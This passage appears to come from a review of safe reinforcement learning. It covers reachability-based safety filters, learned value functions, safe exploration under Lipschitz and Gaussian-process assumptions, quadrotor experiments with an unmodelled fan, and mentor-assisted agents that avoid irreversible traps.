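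For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate V. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. It also reports results for a racing car whose input had more than 16,000 dimensions. But if the network puts V slightly above zero where the true value is below, the filter can let the learner enter an unsafe state. *ConDR* (2026) points out that learned value functions match the exact one only in the limit of perfect training, and proposes conservative approximations. Accuracy matters most at the boundary of the safe set, and *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that this boundary gets harder to approximate as the system becomes more complex.

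Another remedy is to search for states where the network is wrong and retrain it on them. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) warns that in high dimensions such a search may cover only a small part of the region where failures occur. Designers of large systems can therefore have a value function, but they must either accept that it may be wrong or check it separately.

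### Automatic return to the start

A filter that only avoids failure can leave a robot safe but far from home, so someone has to retrieve it before the next training episode. *Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) adds a target region and a deadline to the game, so the controller has to reach the target in time as well as avoid failure. The safe set therefore shrinks as the deadline approaches. For example, a drone that flies at 5 m/s needs 12 seconds to reach a charging station 60 metres away. If it has 10 seconds of battery left, it is outside the safe set even if there are no obstacles nearby.

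They tested the filter on a simulated cart that learns to swing a pole upright. Certain cart positions and pole angles were unsafe, and at the end of each 15-second episode the cart had to be almost still in a small target region. The table gives the share of unsafe training runs, averaged over five repetitions.

| Training method | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| No filter | 99.437% |
| Filter that only avoids failure | 0.563% |
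| Filter that also returns the cart | 0.070% |
| The same, with each episode starting where the last one ended | 0.000% |

The filter barely slowed learning, judging by the rewards in the first ten seconds of each episode. The last row matters most for real robots, because nobody had to reset the cart. Begzadić and colleagues compute the filter before training starts, so it works from the first episode, unlike the learned return policy of Eysenbach and colleagues. But they need a model of the dynamics, and the cart's state has only four dimensions. The filter also has to stay in place after the trained policy is deployed.

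### When the dynamics are unknown

If part of the dynamics is unknown, the designer can compute what might happen under many plausible versions of it. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many versions to draw from a Gaussian process so that at least one is close to the truth with high probability. The controller chooses actions that are safe under all the drawn versions and discards versions that new observations contradict. The method needs a known bound on how irregular the unknown part can be.

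Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, make no assumption of smoothness. They train a neural network to predict the machine's path and compare its predictions with 1,000 recorded runs. They use the errors to calculate how wide a band around a predicted path must be to contain the real one at least 90% of the time. If the band stays clear of all unsafe states for a given number of steps, the path passes the safety check. On a cart with a pole, their policy kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while the policies they compared it with had no useful guarantee beyond 20.

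The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. They check 2,000 starting states, and even if every one passes, their formula gives

(1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83

The first factor allows for the limited number of starting states, the second for the 10% of paths that may leave the band, and the third for the chance that the sample of starting states was misleading. A designer who wants 99% would need a much wider band, which is more likely to touch something unsafe. The certificate also applies only to the finished policy, and Ma and colleagues collect the data to train their network by letting the machine act at random.

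## What can be guaranteed in an unknown environment

An agent in a new environment may have to choose between two actions without knowing which leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent learns what an action does only by taking it, and it can't undo the effect. The agent therefore needs another source of knowledge about untried actions. There are four main ones, and each depends on an assumption that can be false.

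| Source of knowledge | What the designer assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing at a distance | What the sensor measures determines whether a state is safe | Level ground turns out to be soft sand |
| Smoothness | Safety or dynamics change no faster than a known rate | There is a ledge between two measured points |
| A model with bounded error | The real forces stay within the bound | A gust exceeds it |
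| A helper who knows the environment | The helper acts safely, and the agent knows when to ask | The agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one |

Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration without prior knowledge ill-posed, because nobody can certify even one policy as safe. Their method requires at least one policy that is safe under all the dynamics the designer considers possible. In their test with a real race car, they trained the model on recorded drives before letting the car learn online.

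### Why the safe region stops growing

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask how far an agent can get from such a start. Their environment is deterministic. The agent doesn't know exactly where an action leads, but for every state and action it has a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. It may only use state-action pairs in a "feasible zone". A pair belongs to the zone if its state violates no constraint and every possible next state also has an action in the zone, so an agent that keeps to these pairs never has to leave the zone.

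Once the zone is as large as the agent's model allows, any larger zone would include an action that, as far as the agent knows, might lead to a dead end. Before adding that action, the agent has to rule out the dead end without trying the action. It can only use data from inside the zone, and these help only if they narrow the predictions outside it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the dynamics must have some kind of continuity. They assume a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that if two state-action pairs are a distance d apart, the states they lead to are at most L × d apart.

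For example, a robot stands on a platform whose edge is at 3.5 metres. At 2 metres, a certain action took it to 3 metres. Now it is at 2.3 metres and considers the same action:

L = 1.5: it lands at 3 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 3.45 metres at most, so the action is safe

L = 2: it may land at 3 + 2 × 0.3 = 3.6 metres, so it must not try

(The robot must also be able to continue safely from wherever it might land on the platform.)

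The argument requires some connection between the inside of the zone and the outside, and smoothness is only one possibility. If the designer knows the equations of motion and only the robot's mass is unknown, measuring the mass inside the zone improves predictions everywhere. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent could see the heights of nearby squares and knew how high it could climb, which served the same purpose.

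Yang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between two steps. It computes the largest zone the current model allows, then explores that whole zone and deletes every prediction outside it that the new data and the Lipschitz constant rule out. The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. When both stop changing, exploration has reached what they call an equilibrium. The zone may still be smaller than the truly safe one, because the remaining predictions may be too vague to show that anything else is safe.

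They tested this in simulation. In the simplest task, a point moved along a line, and each action changed its speed. The agent had to keep the point's position and speed within limits. At the start, the agent had an exact model of the dynamics only near the centre.

| Assumed Lipschitz constant | Rounds until exploration stopped | Share of the truly safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 (the true value) | 8 | 100% |
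| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 10% added two rounds, but one of 16% stopped exploration almost at once. The size of the region with known dynamics had a similarly abrupt effect. When Yang and colleagues reduced its radius from 2 to 1, the share fell from 100% to 0.44%. A designer who adds a generous safety margin to every assumption may end up with an agent that hardly explores.

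On a pendulum, the agent found only 52% of the safe zone. Yang and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium itself may be that small, or that their algorithm may have missed some predictions it could have deleted, since finding all of them is NP-hard and they use a faster approximate test. On a simulated unicycle steering around an obstacle, the agent found 96%. Yang and colleagues report no constraint violations, but this is weak evidence about real machines because they built the initial predictions around the true dynamics.

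The safe region may also consist of separate parts, like two plateaus with a ravine between them. Yang and colleagues point out that exploration usually expands the zone outward, so the agent will probably find only the part where it starts. Someone would have to place the agent on the other plateau before it could explore there.

Safe policies can be separated in the same way. Vignola and colleagues prove that their algorithm ends with a policy that is nearly optimal among those that can be reached from the initial policies through a continuous series of safe changes. Suppose a car has learned to pass an obstacle on the left, and the route on the right is shorter. If it gradually changes its steering from left to right, it will at some point drive straight into the obstacle. The car may therefore never learn the shorter route, even though that route is safe.

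### A quadrotor and a fan

Fisac and colleagues tested their safety filter on real quadrotors, with a cautious bound on disturbances and with bounds that turned out too narrow. The task was to learn to follow a changing target height in a room without touching the floor or the ceiling, 2.8 metres up. The learning algorithm adjusted the weights that turn errors in height and speed into thrust.

In the first flight, the quadrotor started in mid-air with all weights at zero, so it fell at first. Near the floor, the filter took over and applied full thrust. It kept intervening for a while, which slowed learning because the learner could not observe the effects of its own commands. After about 40 seconds the learner climbed towards the target, and after a minute it roughly followed it. The designers had allowed for unknown accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s², which was enough to prevent a crash.

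In the second flight, the quadrotor replaced this cautious bound with an estimate from its first 10 seconds of data. The new bound was too narrow, so the computed safe set was too large. An online check of the model detected the problem and kept the quadrotor away from the floor until 20 seconds of data had produced a better estimate.

The third experiment introduced a disturbance the designers had deliberately left out of the model. A lighter quadrotor followed a slowly rising and falling target, with a bound of 2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the experimenters switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards, with the strongest effect near the floor. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the online check, but with it, the quadrotor detected the discrepancy, climbed away and avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight.

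The check compares measured accelerations with the model's predictions. A Gaussian process uses the differences to estimate a probability distribution for the unknown disturbance at the quadrotor's current height and speed. From this distribution, the check calculates the probability that the disturbance is within the assumed bound. If that probability falls below a threshold, the backup controller takes over.

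To illustrate, suppose the bound is ±2 m/s² and the initial belief, centred on zero, gives a 95% probability that the disturbance is within it. As the quadrotor descends, the estimated disturbance grows, while the width of the belief stays the same:

estimate 1.0 m/s²: probability 83%

estimate 1.5 m/s²: probability 69%

With a threshold of 80%, the backup controller takes over somewhere between these two estimates, before the estimate itself reaches the bound.

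This worked with the fan because the airflow got stronger towards the floor, so the quadrotor could measure a weak disturbance before it reached a dangerous one. It would have no warning of a sudden gust just above the floor. The check also cannot detect a cable across the room that the designer has not listed as an obstacle, because the cable exerts no force until the quadrotor hits it. The check may detect a failed rotor, but the backup controller needs that rotor too.

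The formal guarantee is local. With at least the calculated probability, the backup controller's action does not reduce the computed safety value at that moment. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee for each decision, this doesn't cover the whole run. Fisac and colleagues also derive a global check of whether the bound is correct at every state on some boundary between the quadrotor and failure. But the numerical methods they considered could handle only about 25 points at a time, so they used the local check in their experiments.

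### Noticing a wrong assumption in time

An agent can detect some wrong assumptions from its own data. If two state-action pairs are 0.1 apart and lead to states 0.3 apart, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 3 (ignoring measurement noise). The agent can compare all its measurements in this way and stop if any pair contradicts the assumed constant. Passing this check does not prove that the constant is high enough, because the dynamics may change faster somewhere the agent has not been.

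Suppose the designer of the robot on the platform assumes L = 1.5, but the floor is slippery at 2.3 metres and the action takes the robot to 3.6 metres. The robot falls, and no earlier measurement shows that the assumption was wrong.

Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the constant from recorded data. The designer draws batches of transition pairs, notes the steepest change in each, and uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the maximum. This works only if the unexplored region resembles the recorded one. They also suggest starting with a constant that is too high and lowering it until the agent can explore, but warn that it must not fall below the true value. In practice, this is dangerous because the zone keeps growing as the constant falls, and the designer has no way to tell when the constant has become too low. The useful range was narrow in their simplest task, where 1.90 worked,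 2.00 did not, and anything below 1.73 would have been unsafe to rely on.

A wrong noise bound is easier to catch before it does harm, because the agent can measure the same safe state many times. If 300 independent readings all stay within the bound, the designer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of readings there would exceed it. But repeated readings will not reveal a constant sensor error, or a sensor that gets worse in dust the agent has not yet reached.

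Yang and colleagues note that an agent with a wrong model still stays safe if the worst outcome it predicts is at least as dangerous as the real one. But the designer cannot check this for an action nobody has tried without already knowing the outcome.

### An agent that rules nothing out

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter study agents that must be able to succeed in any environment a computer could simulate. An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best it could still achieve from its current position. This requirement is weak because even an agent in a trap satisfies it, since no policy could do better from there.

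They nevertheless prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become incapable of destroying itself, which they call incapacitation. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times. There is a possible environment that looks exactly the same so far, but where one more attempt would bring maximum reward forever.
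2. The agent must do well in that environment too, so it has to try again. It therefore tries everything infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising.
3. If one of those courses of action destroys it with a probability of at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out.

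The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents that treat every computable environment as a real possibility. A bounded explorer avoids the theorem's conclusion by never trying some actions, but one of those actions might have led to the best possible outcome.

### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the actions that look best under its current beliefs. If those beliefs give some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's real policy, Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of handing over control approaches zero.

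Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on ten-by-ten grids with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. But its exploration is only as safe as the mentor. They also acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself when acting alone if it generalises badly.

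Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger result under different assumptions. They measure the agent's regret, which is how much less total reward it earns than the mentor would have earned from the same start. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has enormous regret, even though it can still be asymptotically optimal. The environment may have traps and infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent.

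Before acting, the agent looks for a similar state in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. If the nearest one is too far away, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. Otherwise it acts by itself, with occasional random requests to improve its predictions. The key assumption is "local generalization": an action the mentor chose in one state works almost as well as the mentor's own choice in a similar state. For a run of T steps in a state space with n dimensions, the expected number of requests is at most

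constant × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Regret has a similar bound, with an additional logarithmic factor in some cases. Both bounds grow more slowly than T, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and it asks for help less often over time. But in n dimensions, halving the guaranteed rate of requests requires a run 2^(2n+2) times as long, which is 16 times for one dimension and about 67 million times for the twelve dimensions of a quadrotor. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must also measure similarity perfectly, observe the complete state and know a suitable class of policies that includes the mentor's.

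Even with a mentor, an agent needs some kind of smoothness when there are infinitely many states, because it can't ask once in each, as it could in principle if the number were finite. Plaut and colleagues note that avoiding catastrophe in the infinite case is impossible without local generalization, even under their other assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes the related point that an agent allowed to ask for help must also know when to ask.

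*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a more practical method, which trains an agent to recognise irreversible states, avoid them and request help when it is in one. Help at that point can free a robot stuck under a sofa, but it comes too late for a crashed helicopter. The method also still needs thousands of labels marking which states are reversible.

### How much designers know

Fisac and colleagues argue that the designer of a robot always knows something about its dynamics, and that using even approximate knowledge makes the robot safer. In their first flight, for example, a model with only two variables, height and vertical speed, was enough to protect a quadrotor that was learning to fly from scratch. On this view, theorems about agents that rule out no possible environment describe a situation engineers can always avoid.

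Knowing how a system behaves is different from knowing which outcomes would be disastrous, so Amodei and colleagues can doubt that anyone could list every danger in a power grid without contradicting the roboticists. The quadrotor had two failures to avoid, hitting the floor and hitting the ceiling. An engineer may know the equations of a power grid and still overlook a combination of switching operations that would cut off a hospital. A reachability calculation protects only against the failures it is given. Requiring every action to be reversible makes a complete list less important, because the agent then avoids even unlisted permanent damage, provided its model predicts that the damage is permanent.

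Cohen and colleagues suggest that letting a mentor explore for the agent may be safer here than letting the agent explore and relying on the mentor to veto dangerous actions. An experienced mentor may never carry out certain dangerous sequences of actions, simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar, but might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed them, and so might fail to veto them.
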